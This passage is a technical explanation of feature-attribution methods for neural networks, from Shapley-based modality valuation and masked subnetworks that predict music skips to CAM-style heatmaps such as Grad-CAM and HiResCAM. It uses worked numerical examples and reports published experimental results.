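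Shapley methods give other answers mainly because they use other outputs for $V$. Shen and colleagues use the probability of the class that the network predicts, since they want to choose unlabelled clips for people to label and have no correct answers to work with. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation*, do use the correct label. Their $V$ is the number of modalities present if the network's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and they replace missing inputs with zeros before the encoders. The possible cases include these:

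| Right with audio alone | Right with video alone | Right with both | Audio's value | Video's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | no | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A clip for which audio or video alone is enough gets the same attribution values as a clip that needs both, although removing one input would change the prediction much more for the second clip.

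This valuation has the advantage of working clip by clip. Wei and colleagues compare two clips of motorcycling, one in which the motorcycle is hard to make out and one that shows its wheel clearly. Their values are higher for audio in the first clip and for video in the second, while the score behind OGM-GE is higher for video even in the first. Two clips are weak evidence, but the paper also reports a test on a dataset built so that neither modality dominates overall, though one may dominate a given clip. Accuracy on that dataset fell from 83.22% to 83.08% with OGM-GE and rose to 84.71% with extra training on whichever modality had the lower value for each clip.

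In a control on Kinetics-Sounds, the ordinary network reached 62.30% accuracy. Extra training on the modality with the lower value raised accuracy to 66.92%, compared with 64.69% when the modalities were chosen at random. Extra training on the modality with the higher value lowered it to 59.03%. The values therefore help identify which encoder needs more training. This is stronger evidence than an accuracy gain alone, but it still concerns learning rather than the network's reliance on each modality.

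Replacing $V$ with accuracy over a dataset gives one value per modality. Xu and colleagues measure imbalance this way, as does *SHAPE* (2022), which also scores how much modalities cooperate. On a task that requires comparing two sentences, *SHAPE* found little cooperation in a network that combined them only at the last step.

### Reporting the joint effect separately

An ordinary Shapley value gives each modality half of any effect that needs both. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, keep that effect apart. Their method, counterfactual modality attribution, explains classifiers of images with text, but the arithmetic applies equally to audio and video:

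$$\Phi_a = V(a) - V(\emptyset), \qquad \Phi_v = V(v) - V(\emptyset),$$

$$\Phi_{av} = V(a, v) - V(a) - V(v) + V(\emptyset) .$$

The three terms add up to $V(a, v) - V(\emptyset)$. If $V$ is a logit and the modalities are combined only at a linear output layer, $\Phi_{av}$ is always zero.

Hasić and colleagues instead use the log-odds of the predicted class against all the others, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. With three or more classes, this can produce a joint effect even when no hidden unit combines the modalities, so a reported interaction may come from the choice of output. Suppose the audio scores for three classes are 2, 3 and 0, the video scores are 2, 0 and 3, and the bias is zero. The network picks the second class from audio alone and the third from video alone. With both, the scores are 4, 3 and 3, so it picks the first. Audio and video each contribute 2 to the first class's logit, and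 the joint effect is 0. For its log-odds, with zero activations as the reference, they each contribute −0.36 and the joint effect is 1.71. Each modality alone makes the first class less likely because it raises another class's score by more, but the two together make it more likely.

One method uses generative models to search for edited versions of the image and text that change the network's prediction. It uses these edited versions as the reference instead of zero, then restores the original image, the original text or both. This avoids blank inputs but makes the result depend on which edits the search finds. The search is also slow, at 45 to 71 seconds per input.

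The method was tested on two classifiers built to rely on a known modality. Each input paired a coloured digit with a text record that contained another number. One classifier was trained to report the number in the image and the other to report the number in the text, and each was checked on 100 inputs. The method picked the correct modality every time, giving it an average of 87.7% of the credit in the image classifier and 88.5% in the text classifier. InterSHAP, an earlier method that also separates out interactions, was also correct every time. Gradient times input favoured the image in both classifiers. It picked the image on 94.3% of inputs in the image classifier, but picked the text on only 12.0% in the text classifier, where it gave the image 77.3% of the credit.

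### When the inputs mix before the output

Many networks combine audio and video nonlinearly before the output layer, which brings back mixed units. In FiLM, for example, numbers computed from one modality scale and shift the activations of the other. With scaling alone, the output is $y = gv$, where $g$ comes from the audio and $v$ from the video. If $g = 2$ and $v = 3$, the output is 6. As with the mixed unit in the small network, gradient times activation and zero ablation both count the product twice, giving 6 to each modality, while Shapley values give 3 to each. Hasić and colleagues' formulas, with zeros as the reference, give 0 to audio, 0 to video and 6 to the joint effect.

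There is no exact split from which to compute a discrepancy ratio, so researchers use substitutes. When the classifier has several layers, the 2024 follow-up by Wei and colleagues sets the other modality's activations to zero and runs the classifier again. *More Than Vanilla Fusion* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids splitting the logits by computing the ratio from a weight that the network learns for mixing the two modalities. This ratio correlated with the original one. When the network added the two sets of activations together, the two ratios also gave similar accuracy on CREMA-D (63.9% with the learned weight and 63.7% with the original ratio).

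A third option is to multiply gradient by activation at the layer where the modalities meet. Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2023) do this in *MAEA* for networks that control a simulated household robot from camera images, written instructions and the robot's previous action. They compute the products for the network's top output, take the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the products within each modality, and report each modality's share of the total. They chose this norm because it reduces the influence of the many products close to zero.

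At a linear output layer, each product of weight and activation is a unit's contribution to the logit. A group's score is the sum of these products, and their L2 norm can differ from it. Suppose 100 audio units contribute 0.1 each and one video unit contributes 10. Both groups score 10, but their norms are 1 for audio and 10 for video, so audio's share of the total norm is 9%. Contributions of 3 and −3 sum to zero but have a norm of 4.2. A share based on norms measures how large and how concentrated the contributions are, but not whether they raise or lower the logit.

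Jain and colleagues also computed the shares before training, when the networks had random weights. In two of the four networks, most of the credit went to the previous action. They interpret this as a bias built into the network's design. Since an input can have a large share before the network has learned anything, it helps to compare a trained network's shares with those of an untrained one.

In *Attribution Regularization for Multimodal Paradigms*, Yerramilli, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2024) trained networks with a penalty that grows as the audio and video shares move away from a target. They applied it only to the layers after the encoders. On VGGSound, the penalty moved the split from 74% audio and 26% video to 50% each, while accuracy fell from 42.2% to 42.01%. In a stronger network, which also learned from separately trained audio and video networks, the split moved from 57/43 to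 50/50 and accuracy fell from 49.37% to 49.27%.

Redundancy could explain this result, since attribution can shift between modalities that carry the same signal. But the later layers could also have learned larger video contributions that cancel out, which would meet the target by raising video's L2 norm without making the output depend more on the video. Swapping in soundtracks from other clips, before and after adding the penalty, would help distinguish these explanations. Yerramilli and colleagues report only the shares and two measures of predictive performance.

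## A music-skip predictor built from networks that each see part of the input

The audio and video scores were exact because nothing combined the two inputs before the output layer, but such a network can't learn patterns that appear only when the inputs are combined. Afchar and Hennequin (2020), in *Making Neural Networks Interpretable with Attribution*, kept the separate subnetworks and added others that take several input groups. They work at Deezer, a music streaming service, and wanted to predict whether a listener will skip a song. A skip may mean that the listener dislikes the song or is only browsing the catalogue, and a recommender system should treat the two differently. Listeners skip even their favourite tracks almost as often as others. Afchar and Hennequin therefore wanted to know which input groups drove each prediction, such as the earlier skips in the session or the musical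 features of the track.

### Keeping each hidden unit tied to its inputs

The method gives a separate subnetwork to each input subset on a list chosen in advance. The list has to be short because $n$ groups can form $2^n$ subsets. Searching for the right subset afterwards is also hard. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding the smallest set of inputs that is enough to determine a ReLU network's prediction is NP-complete, even when one fixed baseline replaces all the other inputs. Computer scientists generally believe that NP-complete problems have no efficient general solution.

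Take two input groups, $a$ and $b$, and the subsets A (only $a$), B (only $b$) and AB (both). All three subnetworks fit into one ordinary network whose weight matrices have blocks of zeros. The first hidden layer is

$$\begin{bmatrix} h^{A} \\ h^{B} \\ h^{AB} \end{bmatrix} = \text{ReLU}\left( \begin{bmatrix} W^{A} & 0 \\ 0 & W^{B} \\ W^{AB}_a & W^{AB}_b \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} a \\ b \end{bmatrix} \right).$$

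The zero in the top row keeps $b$ out of $h^A$. A fixed mask of zeros and ones multiplies the matrix throughout training, so the zeros stay zero. In later layers, a subnetwork may also read the hidden units of any subnetwork whose inputs it already has:

$$\begin{bmatrix} V^{A,A} & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & V^{B,B} & 0 \\ V^{AB,A} & V^{AB,B} & V^{AB,AB} \end{bmatrix}.$$

AB can use what A and B compute, but A and B receive nothing from AB. Repeating this pattern at every layer ensures that each hidden unit depends only on a known subset of the input, however deep the network is. The same masks work in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, if one divides its attention heads among the subsets.

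Training needs one more restriction. Otherwise, it would trace AB's prediction errors back through the block $V^{AB,A}$ and adjust the weights that compute $h^A$ to reduce them. Those units would still receive only $a$, but they would be trained partly for use in combination with $b$. Afchar and Hennequin therefore stop the gradient at every block that links two different subsets, so that AB can use $h^A$ but only A's own errors change the weights that compute it.

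### Choosing the smallest subset that predicts confidently

Each subnetwork $i$ ends in a tanh unit with a value $F_i$ between −1 and 1. The predicted probability of a skip is $(F_i + 1)/2$, and the absolute value $|F_i|$ serves as a measure of confidence. The selection weight of subnetwork $i$, whose inputs are $S_i$, is

$$\alpha_i = |F_i| \prod_{j:\, S_j \subsetneq S_i} \big(1 - |F_j|\big).$$

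For A and B this is just their confidence. For AB it is $|F_{AB}|(1 - |F_A|)(1 - |F_B|)$, which is close to zero whenever A or B is confident. The network's prediction is the average of the subnetworks' probabilities, weighted by $\alpha_i$:

$$p = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i (F_i + 1)/2}{\sum_i \alpha_i} .$$

Training alternates between computing the selection weights and taking a gradient step with those weights held fixed. In the gradient step, each example counts towards a subnetwork's loss in proportion to that subnetwork's selection weight, so AB learns mainly from examples on which A and B both make uncertain predictions. A and B each have their own loss and weight, so they don't compete as the modalities did in the audio-video classifiers, where one modality's success shrank the errors the other learned from.

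On a scale from −1 to 1, the prediction is

$$2p - 1 = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_k \alpha_k} F_i ,$$

which is again a sum of weights times activations, though the weights now change with the input. A plain contribution would be the whole product for subset $i$. Afchar and Hennequin report $\alpha_i$ instead. It has no sign, and it is small for any subset that contains a smaller subset with a confident prediction. It therefore answers the question "which inputs suffice?" rather than "how much did this group add?"

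### Eight clusters with a known answer

They checked the selection weights on simulated points in a plane, arranged in eight clusters with two possible labels. $x_1$ alone identifies two of the four central clusters, and $x_2$ alone identifies the other two. For the four outer clusters, neither coordinate alone separates the labels. They trained a small network with subnetworks for $x_1$, for $x_2$ and for both. It classified nearly every point correctly, and the selection weights correctly assigned the central clusters to the single-coordinate subnetworks and the outer ones to the joint subnetwork.

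The joint subnetwork could have classified all eight clusters by itself, so high accuracy didn't guarantee this result. The selection rule produced it. These made-up values show how:

| | $F_1$ | $F_2$ | $F_{12}$ | $\alpha_1$ | $\alpha_2$ | $\alpha_{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central point | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Outer point | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

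The joint subnetwork gives the most confident prediction of the three on both points, but its weight on the central point is only 0.05 because $x_1$ alone is enough to predict the outcome there.

Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2021), in *Towards Rigorous Interpretations*, later made the question precise. They look for the smallest set of inputs such that every point in the data with the same values on that set has the same label. One of their examples is the function "$x_1$ and $x_2$", which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If all four combinations are equally common, the answers differ from Shapley values that average the output over the missing inputs:

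| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Smallest sufficient set | Shapley value of $x_1$ | Shapley value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | both | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $x_2$ | 1/8 | −3/8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | either one | −1/8 | −1/8 |

In the middle row, $x_2 = 0$ determines the output whatever $x_1$ is. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is still positive because learning that $x_1 = 1$ makes an output of 1 more likely while $x_2$ is unknown.

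Afchar and colleagues then compared methods on 1,000 synthetic tasks with known sufficient sets, some containing several inputs. The selection rule from the 2020 paper found the right set 79.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for Shapley values that average the output over missing inputs, 22.6% for gradient times input, and 15.7% for a version of SHAP that replaces missing inputs with their means. All the methods used the exact probabilities, so the test is evidence for the rule but not for the trained network. It also favours methods designed to find sufficient sets. On easier tasks, where a single input is always enough, gradient times input was right 32.2% of the time, but 88.4% when it returned only its top-scoring input, which shows that it often ranked the inputs correctly but kept the wrong number of them.

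### Sufficient under which replacements?

Whether a set of inputs is sufficient for a prediction depends on what happens to the other inputs. Bassan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of sufficiency: the prediction stays the same when a fixed baseline replaces the other inputs, stays the same with high probability when random draws replace them, or stays the same for any values they take within some range. They also trained networks to output a small sufficient set with each prediction, using a different kind of masking for each kind of sufficiency.

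Afchar and Hennequin's weights come closest to the second version. Subnetwork A becomes confident when $a$ reliably predicts the label across the values of $b$ that accompany it in the training data. An unusual $b$ can still change the prediction. Suppose $F_A = 0.95$ and we replace $b$ with a value that gives $F_B = -0.95$. Both subnetworks get a weight of 0.95 and their contributions cancel, so the predicted probability falls to about one half. AB's output might resolve the conflict, but its weight is at most $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$. Such conflicts should be rare in ordinary data, since a value of $a$ that nearly always goes with a skip can't often occur alongside a value of $b$ that nearly always goes with no skip. But swapping in $b$ from another example can easily create one. A high selection weight for $a$ is therefore weak evidence about reliance if $b$ could change in ways the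 training data don't cover.

### What the skip predictor found

The Spotify data contain about 150 million listening sessions of 10 to 20 tracks, and the Deezer data contain 10 million longer ones. The network gets the listener's behaviour and the track information for the first half of a session, but only the track information for the second half, where it predicts the skips. Afchar and Hennequin defined eight subsets of the input for Spotify and ten for Deezer. They also tested the method on MovieLens, which contains a million film ratings. The hit rate for MovieLens is how often a film the user rated ranks in the top ten when mixed with 100 random others.

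| | Simple baseline | Ordinary network | Masked subnetworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify, accuracy | 63.0% | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| Deezer, accuracy | 70.1% | 78.9% | 77.7% |
| MovieLens, hit rate | 0.386 | 0.715 | 0.678 |

The Spotify baseline predicts that the listener will repeat their last action, and the Deezer baseline uses their average skip rate so far. The MovieLens baseline is a network that receives only general descriptions of users and films. On both skip tasks, masking lost about a seventh of the ordinary network's gain over the baseline. Some of the Deezer loss may come from the masked network's smaller size, since its hidden layers had 128 units and the ordinary network's had 256. Halving the masked network's size again lowered its score by only another 0.3 points.

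On both services, the subnetwork that used only the listener's behaviour in the first half received the largest selection weights. Afchar and Hennequin conclude that most skips continue an earlier pattern and reveal little about taste, because someone who has the app open keeps skipping and someone who has put the phone away lets the music play. They also report that about 25% of skips in the Spotify data were predictable from track metadata without knowledge of the earlier skips.

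The baselines support the first conclusion without relying on the attributions. For the first track of the second half, repeating the last action is right 74.2% of the time on Spotify, against 80.0% for the ordinary network. However, the selection weights exaggerate the pattern. The behaviour subnetwork has one of the smallest input subsets, and every larger subset that contains this one gets only the remaining weight. A skip attributed to behaviour could therefore still have become less likely with a different song.

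Neither dataset records why people skipped, so the attributions couldn't be compared with the real reasons. Afchar and Hennequin checked that the weights didn't all go to one subnetwork, and they looked at individual sessions. In one session, a Malaysian pop song came up among rock songs, and the weight shifted to a subnetwork based on musical features. This shift is plausible, but one session is weak evidence that the attributions are right.

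The 2021 paper gives a better check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. If $x_1$ suffices at one point, it must also suffice at every point with the same $x_1$. On the synthetic tasks, the selection rule passed this check at 86.9% of points and gradient times input passed at 54.5%. Methods that passed more often also found the right set more often (correlation 0.88). A method that always returned every input would pass too, so passing isn't enough by itself, but the check could still reveal inconsistent attributions in the skip data.

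### A subnetwork that takes every input

The MovieLens network had four subnetworks. The first used only general descriptions, such as the user's age range and the film's genre. The second added a learned vector for the individual user, the third added one for the individual film, and the fourth used all of these inputs. The fourth had the largest selection weight for 34% of items. For those items, the attribution is just "all inputs", and the hidden units behind the prediction are mixed units.

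The masked layout does allow a finer answer, because the last layer of AB reads all three blocks:

$$F_{AB} = \tanh\big( V^{AB,A} h^{A} + V^{AB,B} h^{B} + V^{AB,AB} h^{AB} \big).$$

Before the tanh, this is a sum of one group score for $a$, one for $b$ and one for the two together. Reporting these scores next to the selection weight would show how much of AB's output depends on both inputs together. But training could put nearly everything into the joint term, and then the split would add little.

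### Groups chosen for each input

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains an attention module to pick up to 20 groups for each input, each containing a fifth of the image patches or words. An existing classifier with frozen weights computes a logit $y_i$ from each group with the rest blanked out, so it never receives the whole input. A second module gives each group a score $c_i$, and the final logit is $\sum_i c_i y_i$.

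You et al. group inputs because single inputs can't represent a joint effect. Removing either factor of a product $x_1 x_2$ removes the whole effect, so separate scores count it twice, as happened when audio scaled the video activations. Treating the pair as one group counts it once. More generally, You et al. prove that $m$ groups are enough for a polynomial with $m$ terms, if the groups match the terms.

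Predicting without the full input raises the error rate. On ImageNet-S, a set of labelled photographs, it was 26.7%, against 9.7% for the original classifier, though this was still the lowest among the 15 self-explaining designs compared. On a reading-comprehension task, the gap was smaller (36.6% against 31.8%). The masked skip predictor lost far less accuracy, probably in part because it could fall back on a subnetwork with all the inputs.

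Each product $c_i y_i$ reflects more than group $i$'s own contribution, because the modules that pick the groups and set the scores both depend on the whole input. Suppose two groups have logits of 4 and 2 and scores of 0.75 and 0.25. The final logit is 3.5, of which the second group contributes 0.5. The scores always sum to 1, so removing the second group gives the first a score of 1 and raises the logit to 4, even though the second group's contribution was positive. The effect is the same as that of a mixed unit, except that the mixing happens in the weight instead of the activation.

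A selector with access to the whole input can also fail in a worse way. Afchar et al. construct a network in which the selector works out the label and encodes it in the choice of inputs to keep, so the predictor only has to decode it. Accuracy stays just as high, but the selected inputs don't explain the label. You et al. tested for this by training a separate network to guess an image's class from the group masks alone. It got 0.1% right, which is chance for 1,000 classes, compared with 13.4% for masks from one gradient-based method. The masks are therefore unlikely to encode the class, although the test didn't cover the scores $c_i$. In Afchar and Hennequin's network, the selection weight of a subset depends only on the inputs in that subset, so no selector has access to the whole input.

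### Separate branches after the inputs have mixed

In *CERD*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine four kinds of medical data to classify brain disorders. Their network has one branch for each kind, one for each of the six pairs and a global branch for all four. Each branch $b$ outputs class probabilities $p_b$, and the prediction is the weighted sum $\sum_b w_b\, p_b$. To score the kinds of data, they divide each branch's share of the predicted class's probability equally among the kinds that the branch uses.

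Splitting a joint branch's contribution equally between its inputs is arbitrary, just as it is for a mixed unit. Suppose the brain-scan branch supplies 0.2 of the probability, the genetics branch 0.1 and a joint branch 0.5. Brain scans then get 0.45 and genetics 0.35, even if the joint branch makes no use of the genetic data. The scores also can't be negative, so they can't show that a kind of data lowered the probability of the predicted class.

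A more serious problem is that the features pass through a self-attention layer that mixes all four kinds of data before any branch receives them. The output of the "genetics" branch can therefore change when only the brain scan changes. This mixing may be why adding the branches didn't lower accuracy. The full design reached 65.7% accuracy on the Alzheimer's data, compared with 62.5% with only the global branch.

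An experiment by Wan and colleagues shows that a type of data can receive a substantial score even when it is missing. Their network can fill in a missing type of data by generating features from the others. When they hid the genetic data of Alzheimer's participants, the score for genetics fell from 27.5% to 16.8%. The fall results largely from the formula for $w_b$, which gives lower values to branches that read generated features, though Wan and colleagues take it as evidence that the network relies less on those features. The network had received no genetic data for these participants, so the remaining 16.8% came entirely from their other measurements and from what the network had learned in training.

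They also compared the scores with Shapley values from two classifiers trained separately on the same data. All three methods ranked brain scans first for Alzheimer's disease, and behaviour and environment first for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. That agreement suggests which data are informative about each disorder, but it doesn't show what this network relies on, because the Shapley values come from other classifiers. Processing each kind of data in its own branch before the self-attention layer would give the scores a clearer meaning, but would probably reduce accuracy.

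## Image regions and a network that cannot see part of the picture

Image classifiers usually mix their inputs gradually, unlike the brain-disorder classifier, which mixed them all in a single self-attention layer. Most layers in an image classifier are convolutional, so each hidden unit computes its activation from a small patch of the layer below, and the layer applies the same weights to every patch. The last convolutional layer therefore keeps a rough layout of the picture, with units near the top depending mostly on the top of the image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this layout to locate each contribution in the picture, a technique they call class activation mapping (CAM).

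### From feature maps to a sum over positions

A convolutional layer contains many filters, each a small set of weights that responds to one visual pattern. Applying a filter at every position gives a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values where the pattern occurs. The last convolutional layer may have hundreds of feature maps, each with 14 × 14 or 7 × 7 positions. $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid.

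CAM needs a network that ends in global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean, followed by one linear layer:

$$F_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}, \qquad z_c = \beta_c + \sum_k w_{ck} F_k .$$

Substituting the first formula into the second and changing the order of the sums gives

$$z_c - \beta_c = \sum_k w_{ck} \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w_{ck} A^k_{ij}}_{M_c(i,j)} .$$

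The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map. The sum of its values, divided by $Z$, equals the logit minus the bias. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero and leave out the division. The group score of an image region $R$ is the sum of the values inside it, divided by $Z$, or $S_R = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{(i,j) \in R} M_c(i,j)$.

To display the map, Zhou and colleagues enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph. Most software also drops the negative values and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) objects that such calibration steps are not part of the computation that training optimised, which makes the displayed values hard to interpret. A map that peaks at 0.1 and one that peaks at 10 can look identical after rescaling, so group scores have to come from the raw grid.

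Many networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers, where each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers with pooling and retrained, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. They then drew a box around the brightest part of each map and compared it with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Their best network, trained only on class labels, had an error of 37.1% when allowed five guesses per image. AlexNet, an older network trained on the hand-drawn boxes, had an error of 34.2%. The maps also differed between classes. In one photograph, the map for "dome" highlighted the rounded upper part of a building, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

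But a map can explain a prediction correctly without highlighting the object. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that if a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map should highlight the tracks. Such a map would do badly in a test that compares it with the outline of the train.

### Replacing the weight with a gradient

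In a network with fully connected layers, no single weight connects feature map $k$ to class $c$. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the derivative of the logit instead, averaged over all positions of the feature map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c(i,j) = \text{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} \Big).$$

The ReLU keeps only the positions that count towards the class. In a pooled network the derivative is $w_{ck}/Z$ at every position, so the average is also $w_{ck}/Z$, and Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, except that it is scaled by a constant and its negative values are set to zero.

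With fully connected layers, the derivative can vary from one position to the next, and averaging discards the variation. Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies derivative and activation position by position before summing over the feature maps:

$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \, A^k_{ij} .$$

If a single fully connected layer directly follows the feature maps, without pooling, each position of each map has its own output weight. The derivative equals that weight, so $H_c$ is a sum of weight-times-activation contributions. Its values again add up to the logit minus the bias.

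The difference already shows with one feature map, two positions and no bias. Let the output layer ignore the lower position:

| | Upper position | Lower position |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 3 |
| Output weight | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution to the logit | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (average derivative 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 |
| HiResCAM | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM gives the higher score to the position that has no effect.

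Draelos and Carin trained two networks without pooling on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 classes of object, and measured the distance between each Grad-CAM or HiResCAM map and the weight-times-activation products. For Grad-CAM, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, depending on the class and the network. For HiResCAM, it was always zero because HiResCAM is defined as those products.

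Grad-CAM's maps were often more attractive than HiResCAM's, though less accurate. Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines (31.8% against 29.1% in one network). The extra spread was harmful in chest scans, where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

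HiResCAM's guarantee holds only if a single fully connected layer follows the feature maps. If several follow, HiResCAM still computes gradient times activation and can count a joint effect twice, as gradient times activation did in the network with three hidden units.

### Cutting off the bottom of the picture

For most networks nobody knows which pixels matter, so a suspicious map is hard to refute. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that cannot see part of the image. They started from VGG16, a standard classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and removed its last pooling step so that the final feature maps had 14 × 14 positions. In the first fully connected layer, they set every weight from the bottom nine rows of these maps to zero and kept those weights at zero throughout training.

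The top five rows still depend on pixels some way down the picture, because convolutional patches overlap. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the patches back to the input and found that the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. They call this strip the dead zone. The masked network, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photograph, classified 66.5% of validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. They think accuracy fell so little because ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the centre.

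They then made two test sets of 100 images each, with one image per kind of animal. Each image in the first set, STACK-MIX, joins the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same kind of animal, leaving a visible seam. For the second set, STACK-GEN, they had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw one animal on top of another of its kind, then cropped the picture so that the lower animal was mostly in the dead zone. In both sets, the dead zone contains evidence for the right class that this network can't use.

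For each image they computed a map for the predicted class, enlarged it to 224 × 224 and measured how much of its strength lay in the dead zone:

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{rows } 171\text{–}224} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the enlarged map and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ is the L2 norm. A correct map would score zero.

| Strength in the dead zone, average μ (%) | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
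|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM reweight the derivatives before averaging them. Score-CAM and Opti-CAM mask the image with enlarged feature maps and use the network's response to set the coefficients. EigenCAM takes the dominant pattern in the activations and uses neither the class nor the output weights, so its output cannot reflect the network's mask.

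Because $\mu$ is a ratio of norms, a flat map would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or 49%, rather than 24%. A map with Grad-CAM's average of 22.7% has only about 5% of its squared strength in the dead zone, so the maps are clearly fainter there than elsewhere. EigenCAM does no better than a flat map. The scores vary a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points for Grad-CAM on the first set. But the correct score is exactly zero, and seven of the eight methods score above that on both sets.

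Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result about a much simpler, untrained network. It has one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest activation in each block, and one linear layer. They set the lower half of the linear layer's weights to zero, so it ignores half of the picture. The remaining weights are random. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the picture isn't black, even in the ignored half. This is largely because Grad-CAM applies a ReLU. The random output weights average zero, so before the ReLU a position's score is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, which makes the average positive. The theorem shows that nothing in Grad-CAM suppresses a region that the later layers ignore, but only the experiment shows that the problem persists in a trained network.

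### One coefficient for a whole feature map

Apart from EigenCAM and HiResCAM, every method in the table multiplies each feature map by a single coefficient. For example, a filter that responds to fur has a feature map that is active on both animals in a STACK-GEN picture. Only the upper animal can affect the logit, so the coefficient reflects how the later layers use fur in the upper rows. The method multiplies the whole map by that coefficient, so the lower animal's fur gets a positive score too.

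One might suspect the gradient, given its other failures. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, did away with it in response to criticism of gradient-based maps. They set an entire feature map to zero, run the later layers again and use the relative drop in the logit as the coefficient:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{z_c - z_c^{(-k)}}{z_c},$$

where $z_c^{(-k)}$ is the logit without map $k$. In the two-position example, the logit falls from 2 to 0, so the coefficient is 1. That correctly measures how much the logit depends on the feature map as a whole. But multiplying it by the activations gives 2 for the upper position and 3 for the lower one, which is the same mistake as Grad-CAM's. In the masked network, AblationCAM scored 21.0% on the first test set, hardly better than Grad-CAM. Zeroing one position at a time would have given the correct 2 and 0, at the cost of many more runs. The choice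 between gradient and perturbation matters less here than whether the method examines whole maps or single positions.

The original CAM cannot fail in this way. Average pooling gives every position the same weight, so the output layer can't use a feature map in one place and ignore it in another. A pooled network could ignore the lower rows only if the pooling were changed, for example to average over just the top five rows, and CAM's formula would then no longer apply. The failure can arise when people use CAM's extensions on networks whose later layers treat positions differently. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, three common families of image classifier, as pooled designs. For these, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer once negative values are removed and the maps are put on the same scale.

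AblationCAM comes close to the others on such networks. In their supplement, Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each image and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On a ResNet with 20% of the pixels, the average drop was 31.0% with AblationCAM and 31.7% with Grad-CAM. The gap was wider on VGG16, which has fully connected layers. With 30% of the pixels, the average drop there was 38.9% with AblationCAM and 43.4% with Grad-CAM.

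CAM and AblationCAM can produce different heatmaps even on a pooled network, because AblationCAM's coefficient also depends on how active a feature map is. If one feature map has weight 1 and mean activation 4, and another has weight 4 and mean activation 1, each supplies half of a logit of 8, so AblationCAM gives both a coefficient of 0.5. CAM uses the weights, 1 and 4. Where both feature maps have the same activation, AblationCAM attributes the same amount to each, while CAM attributes four times as much to the second.

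### Hidden positions are not image regions

HiResCAM has a zero in the table, but it makes the opposite error, which the table does not show. Its enlarged map is zero from pixel row 89 downwards, which is 61% of the image, though the dead zone covers only 24%. HiResCAM therefore gives no score to the 82 rows in between, more than a third of the image, even though they can change the prediction.

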